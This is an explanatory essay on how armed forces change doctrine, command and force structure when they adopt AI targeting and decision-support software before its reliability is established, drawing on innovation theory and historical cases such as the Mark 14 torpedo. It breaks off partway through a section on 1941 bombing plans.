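# How military doctrine changes when AI-enabled targeting and decision support are adopted before their reliability is established

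## What are doctrine, AI-enabled targeting and unproven reliability?

Military doctrine is the officially taught account of how a force fights. It shapes how soldiers train, what equipment the force buys, how it organizes its units and how its staffs write plans. Several armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help choose targets and plan operations, and some have begun to change their doctrine, units and headquarters to suit it. They have often done so before anyone independent of the developers had measured the software's error rate. This has many precedents, but it is dangerous here because the software informs decisions about whom and what to strike.

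### Doctrine, forces and command

The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) describes American joint doctrine, which covers operations involving more than one service, as official advice on the use of forces. It distinguishes doctrine from policy, which assigns tasks and can create new roles. But the preface to the American targeting manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), requires commanders to follow the manual unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. The Department of Defense adds a term to its dictionary only if the term reflects existing capabilities and practices.

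Alongside doctrine, a military has a force structure, which is the number, type and organisation of its units, people and equipment. It also has command arrangements, which determine who may decide what, at which headquarters, and on whose advice.

A change in doctrine, command arrangements or force structure usually leads to changes in the others. Suppose an army's new doctrine requires its forces to hit mobile ballistic missile launchers during the few minutes they stop to fire. A senior headquarters that sees a launcher late will decide too late, so command arrangements have to change. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend giving the authority to decide to whichever headquarters has the best information and a direct line to the crews who will shoot. Force structure then changes too, because that headquarters may be small and now needs data links, shared displays, a lawyer within reach and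 somebody trained to estimate civilian harm.

The chain can also start with the equipment. If a machine gives a small headquarters a better picture than the larger headquarters above it has, the army comes under pressure to move authority down and then to rewrite the manual. If the picture later turns out to be worse than everyone believed, the army will have to move the authority and the people back as well as switch off the machine.

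### The targeting cycle

Targeting means selecting and ranking targets and matching a response to each. The United States has entered a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine because the alliance defines "target" more broadly than American forces do. This section follows the broad American sequence, whose steps can overlap or run at the same time. An imagined case, a warehouse that may hold missiles, illustrates most of the steps.

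The cycle begins when a commander sets objectives and priorities, states what the staff may strike, and chooses measures that will show whether the strikes worked. In the next step, target development, analysts study the enemy as a set of systems, such as air defence or fuel supply, and look for the parts whose loss would matter most. They open an electronic folder for each candidate, which for the warehouse would hold its position, its imagery and the reasons for thinking it holds missiles. They check the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and keep a separate no-strike list of places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Intelligence agencies may vet the folder too, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff make that step optional and reserve it for targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or that may also serve civilians. They write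 that vetting every target would strain the agencies' capacity. A method that produces many more candidates therefore increases the demand for vetting that was already limited.

The next step is positive identification, in which the staff use observation and analysis of the object's characteristics to establish that it is what they think it is. They do this during target development and again before the strike, and the process stops if they cannot identify the object.

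The next step is to estimate harm to civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), since replaced by a later edition, reduces this to five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon, or a different way of using the same one, spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many casualties will the attack probably cause? Is that harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, or does a higher commander need to decide?

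To answer the second question, analysts draw a hazard area around the target, using a radius from official tables. The radius allows for the weapon's dominant effects, such as blast or fragments, and for its total error. Total error combines the radius around the aimpoint within which 90% of weapons land with the radius within which the target's true position lies 90% of the time.

total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

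A weapon with a delivery error of 3 metres, aimed at a target whose position the analysts know to within 4 metres, has a total error of 5 metres. If no civilian object lies inside the hazard area, the estimate is "low" and the method supports the attack. If one does, the analysts move to a finer calculation with tighter restrictions on weapon and fuse. The method has five levels, and the last produces an expected number of casualties. If that number exceeds a cut-off in the rules of engagement, the case normally goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

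This calculation is careful and allows for bombs landing in the wrong place, but it assumes that the target has been correctly identified. It also assumes that weapons function as designed, and it leaves out people who happen to be passing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff report in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, though they give no figures and the statement reflects operations only up to 2015. The footnote is still relevant because identification is the task that image-recognition software is now meant to help with.

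Legal review accompanies all of this because commanders should have a military lawyer available at every level. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on international humanitarian law (the law of war), identifies three decisions: whether the object is a military objective, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and whether the attackers have taken effective precautions. Each depends on the quality of the sources, data and methods behind the intelligence. A lawyer who approves the warehouse folder relies on whatever filled it, including software. The legal answer can also change, since a building that enemy troops occupy may be a lawful target but may stop being one when they leave.

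After the analysis, the commander approves a ranked list of targets, planners assign aircraft or missiles, and orders go out. Deliberate targeting covers planned targets, while dynamic targeting covers those that appear or become reachable during current operations, usually the present 24 hours. The steps of dynamic targeting are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The same general standards apply to both kinds, though in dynamic targeting the staff may know less about the object before they fire. After a strike, analysts assess the damage, the weapon's performance, the harm to civilians and whether a second strike is warranted. This assessment is also the main chance to discover whether the object was identified correctly.

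### Where software helps

Computers were part of the targeting cycle long before the present generation of AI. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff were already urging commanders to automate its steps where possible, while warning them not to rely on automation for targeting expertise. They gave weather data as an example. Someone who receives it automatically from a program may not know its weaknesses, or whether a forecaster has looked at it, and may then take a targeting risk based on expired information.

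The change is the spread of learned systems, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) survey the military uses in *Stop Saying "AI"* and object to discussing them all under one name. Their survey and the American manual together suggest five tasks.

| Task | Place in the cycle | What the software does |
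|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | Target development, positive identification | Picks out vehicles, weapons or buildings in images and video |
| Merging sources | Target development | Combines satellite, radar, acoustic and text data into one picture |
| Ranking targets | Prioritisation | Scores people or places by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat |
| Matching weapons to targets | Capabilities analysis, before approval | Calculates which weapon would achieve the desired damage with the least force |
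| Drafting plans | Planning before and after approval | Writes summaries and briefings, or generates and compares courses of action |

Weapon matching is the oldest of these and relies largely on measured weapons data. Much of the public description of the others comes from vendors, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the marketing of Palantir, an American software company, without scrutiny. One product may cover several rows. The leading example is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-built platform that American headquarters use to combine sensor data, find targets and manage strikes.

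All five tasks are decision support, in which software sorts information or recommends an action and a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, however, selects and engages targets without human input at the time. Decision-support systems date from the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees, and missiles that home in on radar transmitters by themselves have existed for decades. Some recent drones fall between these categories, because a human flies them until jamming cuts the link, and then software finishes the attack.

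Wood and colleagues think narrowly limited autonomous weapons and decision support raise different worries. With the weapons, the main worry is whether the machine is reliable and predictable. Decision support adds a worry about the effect on the person who receives the recommendation, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The distinction is useful, but it should not suggest that reliability matters less when a human decides. Wood and colleagues point out that software which only processes intelligence can make the same mistake, just as badly, as software that nominates targets, though the two differ in what their output leads to.

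AI systems also differ in what they produce. An image classifier labels objects in a picture, for example as "tank" or "lorry", and anyone who knows what was there can count the false alarms and misses. A language model produces text, and there may be no single correct text to compare it with. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can present wrong information confidently and invent justifications for it, which may make users more likely to accept a bad recommendation. A headquarters may have good test results for its classifier but know very little about the reliability of the language model that writes up the classifier's findings.

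### Reliability, and three ways of lacking proof

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require of it under stated conditions. A detector's reliability therefore has to be given for a particular task and setting, such as finding tanks in clear daylight from a given height. Reliability is established only when someone independent of the maker has measured the system's performance in conditions like those of actual use, and the error rates are known.

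Bombs come fairly close to this standard. A joint body of the American services produces the weapon-effects tables that analysts use, sets numerical thresholds for them and updates them every year. At the first three levels of the civilian-harm estimate, for instance, an unprotected person standing outside the radius should have less than a 10 percent chance of being seriously wounded. The published method gives no matching figure for the chance that the target is misidentified in its folder.

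Manufacturers sometimes cite the size of the training set in place of an error rate, although it doesn't measure how often a system errs. The South Korean firm Hanwha advertises an anti-tank missile whose algorithm was trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues doubt that this is enough, noting that the images would make less than ten hours of film. Their doubt is reasonable, but the conversion to film proves little, because well-chosen stills can be far more varied than continuous footage.

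For some tasks, it may be impossible to establish how often a system is right. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, which lack both accurate models and directly observed data. Software that matches weapons to targets relies mostly on physical laws. A planning tool that forecasts an enemy commander's next move has to predict human behavior, and no amount of testing will remove the uncertainty in doing so.

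People who call a military system "unproven" may mean that nobody has tested it, that it has been tested only in other conditions, or that it performed poorly in tests and the force fielded it anyway. Each situation needs a different remedy, so confusing them leads to mistakes in arguments about early adoption.

If nobody has tested a system, its error rate is unknown and needs to be measured. But to outsiders, an untested system looks much like one whose test results are secret. The US Army has received two Titan vehicles, which are Palantir lorries that carry targeting software. Wood and colleagues could find little about how they work, but the army may know more.

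Even familiar weapons may be used in conditions that differ from those in which they were tested, which is a subtler problem. The tables of bomb effects assume rolling terrain and soft soil, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that the danger radius can be significantly larger on flat open ground. An analyst can allow for that because the physics is well understood. According to CSET, learned systems are prone to fail when the setting differs meaningfully from their training data, and the user may not know which differences matter. A good result from a desert exercise is therefore much weaker evidence of how a system will perform in a European winter. The remedy is to test again there or restrict use to the conditions already tested.

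Fielding a system with a known weakness can be the easiest of the three to defend, because testing has shown which of its reports to doubt. Armed forces already accept known weaknesses in their own procedures. When time is short, American commanders may let a forward observer or an aircrew estimate civilian harm in place of a certified analyst at a headquarters. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that creates more risk. They accept it for fleeting targets, typically bar it from the more refined calculations, and want a certified analyst somewhere in the chain of approval. The same approach can work for software, provided that its operators, and not only its buyers, know the test results. A staff that knows its detector confuses fuel tankers with missile carriers can demand a second source for every missile carrier the detector reports.

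## Why do armed forces reorganise around a technology before it is proven?

An armed force needs years to reorganise, and it cannot fully test the result in peacetime. Military Strategy Magazine argued in 2023 that only combat shows whether an innovation has succeeded. Even combat can be a poor test, because forces often use new equipment in small wars while preparing for a large one. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* describes this problem in the American forces, whose recent innovations have done well in conditions quite unlike those they were designed for.

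Commanders who insist on full proof that a technology works may get it only by losing a battle. Armed forces cannot avoid sometimes acting on weak evidence, and scholars disagree about what drives them to do so and when it goes wrong.

### From Soviet theory to the Pentagon

The most influential argument for acting early began in the Soviet Union, where a group of officers concluded in the 1970s and early 1980s that electronics were about to transform conventional war. The best known was Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977 to 1984. The officers worried most about what they called the reconnaissance-strike complex, which linked a command post to accurate long-range missiles and to sensors that could find armoured columns far behind the front. Ogarkov argued in 1984 that such weapons were making conventional forces nearly as destructive as nuclear ones. Soviet writers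 called a change on this scale a military-technical revolution.

Much of the technology was American, and some of it was still in development. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's think tank, the Office of Net Assessment, later recalled that the United States was laying the groundwork while Soviet theorists thought about the consequences. Because the Soviets seemed so worried, his office decided that more American investment in these systems would be useful to worry them further. This was a reason to fund weapons the enemy feared, whether or not they worked.

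Marshall then asked one of his military assistants, Andrew Krepinevich, to find out whether the Soviets had been right. The two men discussed the question in January 1991, during the first days of the air campaign against Iraq, and wondered how they would recognise a new blitzkrieg if they saw one. Krepinevich first circulated his assessment, *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002), within the government in July 1992. He concluded that a revolution was under way, and thought it might take several decades and could make forces ten or more times as capable.

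Krepinevich's definition of a military revolution has four elements, and German armour between the world wars illustrates all of them. The new technologies were the improved petrol engine and the radio. Engineers combined these in a military system, the radio-equipped tank. Officers then worked out an operational concept, which was to break through on a narrow front and keep going. Finally, the army adapted its organisation by creating the panzer division. Krepinevich regards all four elements as necessary. For AI, an image classifier is a technology and the Maven Smart System is a military system. An army that bought both and changed nothing else would have only two of the four elements.

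Readers who met the term "military-technical revolution" tended to notice the technology and forget the changes in doctrine and organisation. The Pentagon's analysts therefore replaced it with "revolution in military affairs". They took both terms from Soviet writing.

### Why the theory favours moving early

In *Cavalry to Computer*, published in The National Interest, Krepinevich counted as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century, beginning with the archers and pikemen who ended the dominance of armoured horsemen. He found that rival armies usually acquired a new technology at about the same time, and that the advantage went to whichever first worked out how to organise around it. His clearest example is the fall of France in 1940. British and French armoured forces were roughly equal to the German ones in size and quality, and both sides had modern aircraft and radios,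 but the Germans had a better idea of how to use them together and had built units to do it.

If Krepinevich is right, waiting to reorganise is dangerous. A government can buy equipment quickly, but staff colleges, units and careers take years to change, so a force that starts reorganising after its first defeat may be too late.

A simple wager captures the reasoning. Suppose planners think there is a probability p that the revolution is real. If they ignore a real revolution they suffer a loss L, and if they reorganise for a false one they suffer a cost C. Reorganising is then the better bet when

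p × L > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (L + C)

Let L be 100, for a lost war, and C be 5, for some wasted money. The threshold is then 5/105, or about 5%. A general who expects the new technology to disappoint should still reorganise around it if he thinks its chance of working is above that threshold. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how the theory can justify a very large change on very little evidence. The result depends heavily on the assumption that a mistaken reorganisation wastes only a little money.

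History supports the case for adopting early less clearly than the argument requires. Krepinevich lists only revolutions that happened, not those that enthusiasts announced but that never came, so readers cannot tell from his list how often early believers were right. His list also includes a pioneer that lost its lead. France was ahead in steam warships and ironclads in the 1840s and 1850s, until Britain copied the ideas and overtook it.

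The 1992 assessment was more cautious than the slogans it inspired. Krepinevich called his suggestions very tentative. Marshall's foreword mentions war games, field exercises, experimental units and small purchases of prototypes as possible ways to identify and foster the right innovations. All of these produce evidence before the whole force has to commit to an innovation.

### Doubts about military revolutions

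In *Strategy for Chaos* (2002), the strategist Colin Gray treated revolutions in military affairs as a category that scholars had invented to make sense of history, and he doubted that it was much use to anyone planning a war. He saw technology as only one of strategy's many dimensions, which also include politics, geography, logistics and leadership. The enemy also adapts. A force may therefore carry out a real revolution and still lose, as Germany did five years after its armour had beaten France in six weeks.

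The political scientist Stephen Biddle disputed the widespread view that the Gulf War had proved the Soviet theorists right. In *Military Power* (2004) he argued that since 1918 competent armies have survived modern firepower by spreading out, using cover and coordinating their infantry, tanks and artillery. The Iraqis did this badly. Some of their tank crews heaped sand around their vehicles at ground level, which gave away their positions and stopped very little. American weapons were devastating against the Iraqis, but Biddle expected them to achieve far less against an enemy that knew how to hide. If he is right, the victory of 1991 was partly a result of Iraqi mistakes and led planners to overestimate the technology.

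The same dispute has continued over Ukraine. The World's *Unmaking modern strategy* (2022) asked, a few weeks into the full-scale invasion, whether drones there were a real innovation or just good at producing shareable footage. Biddle argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that tank losses in Ukraine were similar to those in the world wars. The Hill's *The fine line between military innovation and empty promises* accepts that small drones helped Ukraine, but adds that the country had to mobilise much of its society and lost tens of thousands of people. All three judgments date from the early part of the war and concern drones more than headquarters software, so they are weak evidence about AI.

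Some people accept what AI can do but still doubt that it will revolutionise war. Biddle's argument would apply even to a detector that never made a mistake, because an enemy who hides well gives it less to detect. Others doubt only the timing. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a 2026 article on American weapons programmes, applies the futurist Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. If he is right, a force that rewrites its doctrine in the first few years does so while it expects too much of the technology, even if the technology eventually meets those expectations.

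### What pushes an armed force to change

The theory of military revolutions gives a reason to move early, but it does not explain why only some forces do. Most research on that question began by trying to explain why militaries do not change. Sickler (2021) observes in *The Technology Triad* that existing models assume militaries generally resist change and need an outside influence to make them innovate.

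Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces dislike innovation because it disrupts their routines and makes the next war harder to plan for. Civilian leaders step in when a foreign threat grows, often with the help of dissenting officers. In the late 1930s, British ministers who feared the German air force pushed an air staff that preferred bombers to invest in fighters and the new radar network that would guide them. In this account, fear makes leaders accept a technology with less proof that it works. The radar network worked, but ministers would have felt the same urgency about a device that did not. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 also came from civilian leaders. According to GovConWire's *The New Innovation Ecosystem at the Department of War*, it aims at an "AI-first" military.

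In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen gave civilians a smaller part in military innovation. He argued that peacetime innovation succeeds when respected senior officers develop a new theory of victory (how the next war will be fought and won) and then open a path to promotion for younger officers who practise it. Rear Admiral William Moffett did this for American naval aviation in the 1920s, and in 1926 Congress reserved command of aircraft carriers for aviators. The navy had few carriers then, so its officers tried out their ideas in war games.

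Rosen's theory implies that a force must commit people to an idea long before it is proven, because a new generation of officers takes decades to rise. This is risky because officers whose careers depend on the idea have reason to defend it when evidence contradicts it. Rosen was more cautious about equipment, favouring flexible research and delaying large purchases until planners knew more. An armed force that followed his advice on AI might train specialists now and wait before buying one system for every headquarters.

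Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that whether a force adopts an innovation depends on how much the innovation costs and how far the force must change to use it. Few navies adopted aircraft carriers because carriers were expensive and required extensive reorganisation. In this theory, a successful demonstration in war encourages others to follow, but an army that lacks the money or the flexibility will not adopt even a proven weapon. A plausible extension of the theory is that a rich and flexible force may adopt an unproven weapon because it can absorb the loss if the weapon fails. Software is cheap compared with an aircraft carrier, so on Horowitz's reasoning many forces will be able to buy it, but far fewer will be able to reorganise around it successfully.

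None of these theories fully explains excessive enthusiasm. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* attributes it to a mixture of psychology, culture and self-interest. People underestimate how long projects take and look for evidence that confirms their hopes. The American military prides itself on a "can-do" attitude. The services compete for money, so programme managers have a reason to exaggerate. One of the article's examples is the electromagnetic rail gun, which officials and contractors described as revolutionary. The US Navy spent about $500 million on it over fifteen years and cancelled it in 2021 because the barrels wore out quickly and ships could not supply enough power.

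Optimism does not fully explain why armed forces reorganise around unproven technology. The navy was too optimistic about the rail gun and wasted money on it, but never reorganised the fleet around it. Optimism is common in weapons programmes, so an armed force that damages itself by acting on it must also have done something else.

### Kuo's theory of harmful innovation

Kendrick Kuo (2022) argues in *Dangerous Changes* that military innovation can leave a force less effective than before, and that this is most likely when the force is already overstretched. By contrast, scholars have usually treated innovation as a good thing that some armed forces fail to achieve. Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck define it as a change in the conduct of warfare that is meant to increase military power, which leaves open whether the change succeeds.

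When a service takes on more commitments while its resources shrink, its senior officers cannot meet those commitments with the forces they have, so they gamble on a radically new capability that is supposed to do more with less. They pay for it by cutting older capabilities before they have good evidence that the new one works. In war, the new capability cannot accomplish the mission alone, and the enemy exploits the absence of the old ones. Combat units then have to recover the older methods while they are fighting.

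An army that concentrates on a new weapon can suffer from what it neglects, even if the weapon works. This happened to the British army with tanks.

If a mistaken reorganisation destroys the ability to fight in the old way, as Kuo's theory suggests it can, C is much larger than a wasted budget. Raising C from 5 to 50, with L still at 100, raises the threshold from about 5% to 33%. An overstretched force has the least to fall back on, so its C is especially high. It is also the most tempted to gamble, because its leaders see no other way to meet their commitments.

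### British and German armour

The published article is based on the British case. Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, compares that case with German armour and with two American cases from the early Cold War.

After 1918 the British army had a larger empire to police and less money to do it with. Until 1932 governments planned on there being no major war for ten years. J.F.C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, the best-known British advocates of the tank, also assumed that Britain would keep holding the balance between the European powers, according to The National Interest's *No End of a Lesson*. A small mechanised force seemed to offer the same influence for less money and with fewer deaths than the mass army Britain had used in the First World War.

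The army created an Experimental Mechanized Force in 1927, held inventive exercises and wrote a doctrine of fast manoeuvre. According to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, Kuo judged that the doctrine relied too much on tanks and too little on combined arms, in which infantry, artillery and tanks protect one another.

The consequences became clear in North Africa in 1941 and 1942, when British tanks repeatedly advanced onto German anti-tank guns without enough infantry or artillery to deal with them. The usual British tank gun fired solid shot, which could pierce armour but did little to a gun crew in a pit. In Operation Battleaxe, in June 1941, the British lost about 90 tanks in three days and the Germans about a dozen. In 1942 the British army reorganised its armoured divisions, replacing one of the two tank brigades in each with infantry.

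From 1935, Germany built panzer divisions that combined tanks with motorised infantry, artillery and engineers. Only ten of the more than one hundred German divisions in the 1940 campaign were panzer divisions, and most of the others marched on foot with horse-drawn supplies. Rearmament after 1933 had allowed the army to add tanks without giving up much else. This fits Kuo's theory well, because the army with growing resources kept its older capabilities and performed better.

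Some of the history fits Kuo's argument less well. In the 1920s the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, although it had to plan against both France and Poland. Few armies have had a wider gap between their tasks and their means, yet German officers did much of their best thinking in those years. Kuo could reply that the army had little left to cut, and that its funding increased before it formed the panzer divisions. The British gap is also disputable. The National Interest notes that interwar Conservatives wanted to minimise military requirements as well as budgets, and a force with modest requirements is not obviously overstretched.

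British defeats in the desert also had causes other than doctrine. British tanks often broke down, the government sent experienced troops to Greece in early 1941, and in the first half of 1942 Rommel was reading an American attaché's reports on British plans. The British reorganisation of 1942 is good evidence that too little infantry was a problem, but it is impossible to tell from the campaign how much this contributed to the defeats.

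### The pentomic division

The US Army's experience in the 1950s is closer to the adoption of untested software, because nobody had ever fought the kind of war the army was reorganising for. President Eisenhower relied on nuclear bombers to deter the Soviet Union and cut the army from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to fewer than 900,000 in 1960, although American commitments in Europe and Asia remained. The army was competing with the other services for money, so it needed a part in nuclear war.

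The US Army found a role in what planners called limited atomic war. War on the Rocks describes this as a battlefield nuclear war in which neither side fired long-range missiles at the other's population. From 1956 the army reorganised its divisions to fight such a war. The new "pentomic" division replaced the old regiments and battalions with five battle groups, which would spread out so that a single bomb could not destroy more than one of them. They would come together to attack and then scatter again. General Maxwell Taylor, the army's chief of staff, wanted units that could travel by air, and told Congress in 1957 that he would train the whole army as it had trained its airborne divisions in the Second World War.

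Equipment followed the same idea. In 1961 the army fielded the Davy Crockett, a launcher meant to give battalion commanders their own nuclear weapon. It could throw a small warhead about 1.25 miles.

Exercises soon showed that the smaller division lacked the strength for a long conventional fight and that its commander had to control too many separate units with inadequate radios. No exercise could show how soldiers would behave after a real nuclear strike, or whether a limited atomic war would stay limited. The army nevertheless converted divisions across the force within a few years. It began to abandon the design in 1961 and replaced it with the ROAD division, whose three brigade headquarters could command different mixtures of battalions. By then, President Kennedy's administration was spending more on conventional forces.

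This sequence closely matches the first three steps of Kuo's theory: cuts, then the gamble, then the loss of conventional strength. The Hill adds a psychological reason for the army's confidence. It compares the pentomic army with the Allies before 1914, who, according to the historian Michael Howard, planned for a short war because they did not dare imagine a long one. In the 1950s, people wanted to believe that armies could fight and win a nuclear war because the alternative was so terrible. Overstretched leaders may misjudge the evidence in the same way because they need the new capability to work.

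The pentomic division is evidence that an army can reorganise around an untested idea and then have to undo the change at great expense. Because the division never fought a war, there is no proof that the reorganised army would have performed worse in battle than the one it replaced, although the exercises make this likely for a conventional war.

### Overstretch or poor testing?

A newer theory explains some of the same cases differently. In *The Innovation Gamble*, a dissertation of June 2026, Magula argues that whether armed forces keep an innovation or later reject it depends on how they manage the change. They must be able to test the concept rigorously before spreading it across the force, and to put someone in control of doctrine, equipment and organisation together. Magula examines eight cases, including British and German armour, the pentomic division and the Polaris submarine missile.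 In all eight, the outcome matched whether the force had these two capacities.

A perfect score is weaker evidence when one researcher has chosen the cases and judged both the process and the result. Magula also measures something different from Kuo. He asks whether the organisation kept the change, and an armed force can keep a bad change for decades if no war exposes it.

The two theories are partly compatible, because overstretched leaders have a motive to skip tests that might rule out their only solution. They disagree about a force that is short of resources but tests carefully. Magula would expect it to do well, while Kuo would still expect trouble if it cut older capabilities to pay for the new one. The US Army's doctrine after Vietnam fits either theory, because development and funding improved together. The army published Active Defense in 1976, when money was tight, and replaced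 it in 1982 with AirLand Battle, which was better developed, lasted longer and coincided with a large increase in spending.

Kuo's theory is useful in practice for judging AI because outsiders can often see what a force is cutting even when its test results are secret. If targeting software fails, a headquarters that kept its analysts can return to the old method, but one that has dismissed them or stopped training their replacements cannot do so quickly.

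## What happened when doctrine was built on weapons that had not been proven?

American forces went to war in 1941 with an unreliable torpedo and an untried theory of bombing, and in 1965 with missiles that mostly missed. All three cases are unusually well documented. The services had some test results beforehand, but these came from conditions much easier than combat. The cases are useful evidence of how faults stay hidden and how long a force can take to accept that its equipment has them. Historians know them well because they went badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often early adoption goes badly.

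### The Mark 14 torpedo

In the 1920s the US Navy expected its submarines to fight alongside battleships. Enemy battleships had an outer hull that absorbed explosions against the side, so the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance developed a magnetic exploder, the Mark 6, to sense the steel hull above and set off the warhead under the keel, where the ship had no armour. Then the fleet became too fast for submarines to keep up with, and their main task became sinking merchant ships, for which a simple contact exploder would have been enough. As Matthews explains in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (2011), the Navy never changed the exploder requirement. When war came, the Navy had few Mark 14 torpedoes, so it told captains to rely on the magnetic exploder and fire only one torpedo at each target.

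The Bureau had tested the exploder against a real vessel in May 1926. Its official wartime history, in the chapter *Torpedoes*, records that the first shot sank an old submarine. Frank Blazich, a Smithsonian curator writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, counts two shots and says the first passed under the target without exploding. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* describes photographs of both, so one of the two shots probably succeeded. The Bureau made no other destructive test before the war because money was short and, according to the Naval Undersea Museum, the Navy feared using up its small stock of torpedoes.

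Secrecy made this worse because, until 1941, the Bureau hid the exploder from the fleet and issued a dummy in its place, so the officers who would depend on it could not report its faults. The exploder detected changes in the earth's magnetic field, which varies with latitude, but the Bureau tested it mostly at one magnetic latitude.

The torpedo also ran too deep. The Navy's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, had a recorder meant to detect this, but the recorder and the depth control both worked from water pressure, and both were badly placed on the torpedo. They erred in the same way, so each seemed to confirm the other. Occasional firings through nets gave different depths, but the engineers discounted them because nets hang unevenly in a current. Practice torpedoes also carried lighter heads than live ones, and crews set them to pass beneath the target ship to avoid damage, but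 nobody measured how far beneath it they ran.

The Bureau had warnings that its torpedoes were unreliable. In 1938 a destroyer command off California found that half its torpedoes malfunctioned, and many came up with mud on their noses after hitting the seabed 90 feet down. The Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance. In 1939 a physicist spent about a week at Newport, found four causes of premature explosion and told the Bureau that its engineers were not testing the exploder properly. The Bureau ordered changes, but they were not enough.

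After Pearl Harbor, captains reported torpedoes that passed under ships, exploded early or struck without exploding. The Bureau sent a team to Hawaii in January 1942. According to Matthews, the team blamed the crews' maintenance and unaggressive captains, and did no test firing. In June, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Western Australia, had torpedoes fired at a fishing net and found that they ran about 11 feet too deep. The Bureau disputed his method, but after more tests it told the fleet on 1 August that the torpedoes ran 10 feet too deep. Earlier that year it had advised captains to aim 10 feet below the keel. Combined with the then-unknown depth error, this put many torpedoes too deep for the exploder to work.

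With the depth corrected, premature explosions became obvious. Submariners thought about 10% of their shots exploded early, while the Bureau thought no more than 2% did. Through a periscope, an early explosion can look like a hit. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered the magnetic feature disconnected in the summer of 1943. Captains then depended on the same exploder's contact mechanism, which was also faulty.

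On 24 July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* crippled one of the largest tankers afloat. It fired 15 torpedoes and its crew claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvoes produced explosions. The captain took one torpedo home, where inspectors found nothing wrong with it. Lockwood, by then at Pearl Harbor, had torpedoes fired into a cliff and warheads dropped onto steel plates. A square hit, the ideal shot, created so much friction that the firing pin moved too slowly to set off the charge, while a glancing hit often worked. A lighter pin fixed the problem, and the exploder was reliable by October 1943, nearly two years into the war.

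The Bureau had some reason for its confidence. According to *Torpedoes*, a fleet report in mid-1943 listed only nine contact failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes fired. Some captains hit with over 60% of their shots and others with under 10%, using the same equipment, so human error was a plausible explanation. Other navies had similar trouble. The Naval Submarine League notes that Admiral Karl Dönitz called the German navy's early torpedo testing "criminal". But patrol reports could not show whether the aim or the torpedo was at fault, so controlled firings were needed. The tests that settled the question required a net, a cliff and steel plate, all of which the Navy had in peacetime. The Bureau's chief, Admiral William Blandy, wrote in 1943 that much of the work could have been done years earlier, even on peacetime budgets. He ordered that no torpedo device become standard until it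 had passed tests as close to battle conditions as possible.

Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had worked on the exploder's design and now commanded submarines in the South West Pacific, resisted longest. He kept the magnetic feature in use until the spring of 1944 because he feared that the fleet would otherwise never use it again. The Bureau went on improving the device but, as he had feared, American submarines did not try it in service again after April 1944.

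Under Kuo's theory, it matters whether a force keeps an older method to fall back on. The Navy appeared to have one in the contact mechanism. Newport had strengthened the mechanism's spring in the late 1930s, but then made torpedoes faster, which cancelled the improvement, and did not discover this before the war. An untested fallback may fail along with the weapon it is supposed to back up.

### Daylight precision bombing

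Between the world wars, instructors at the US Army's Air Corps Tactical School taught that bombers could defeat an industrial country by destroying a limited number of vital targets in daylight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, four officers who had led this school of thought drafted AWPD-1, the air plan of 1941. The plan's text, reproduced in *Victory Plan (Part B)*, shows how they used the doctrine to calculate a number of aircraft.

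Using practice bombing from the second half of 1940, the planners estimated that half the bombs dropped from 20,000 feet would fall within 220 feet of the aiming point in range, and half within 275 feet in direction. For a target 100 feet square, each bomb therefore had a 12.3% chance of being right in range and a 9.7% chance of being right in direction, or about a 1.2% chance of hitting. The planners concluded that a 90% chance of at least one hit required 220 bombs. This was slightly cautious, since the standard formula gives about 190.

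An illustrative example with invented numbers shows why the accuracy figure mattered so much. It uses a simpler measure, the circular error probable C, which is the radius within which half the bombs fall. The chance p that a bomb lands within a radius r of the aiming point is

p = 1 − 2^(−(r/C)²)

If bombs fall independently, the number n needed for a 90% chance of at least one hit is

n = log(0.1) / log(1 − p) ≈ 3.32 × (C/r)²

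If r is 100 feet and C is 300 feet, the attackers need 30 bombs. If C is really 900 feet, they need 270, so a threefold error in the estimate of accuracy produces a ninefold error in the force required.

The 1941 planners understood this. They assumed that errors in war would be 2.25 times those on the practice range, squared that figure, and multiplied the force by five. But the 2.25 came from 15 British attacks on a single target, which was the only evidence of the kind they had. The rest of the calculation was simple:

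- A bomber group put 36 aircraft over a target, so 220 bombers meant about 6 group missions in peacetime conditions and 30 in war.
- There were 154 targets, including power stations, railway yards, oil plants and aircraft factories, which made 4,620 group missions.
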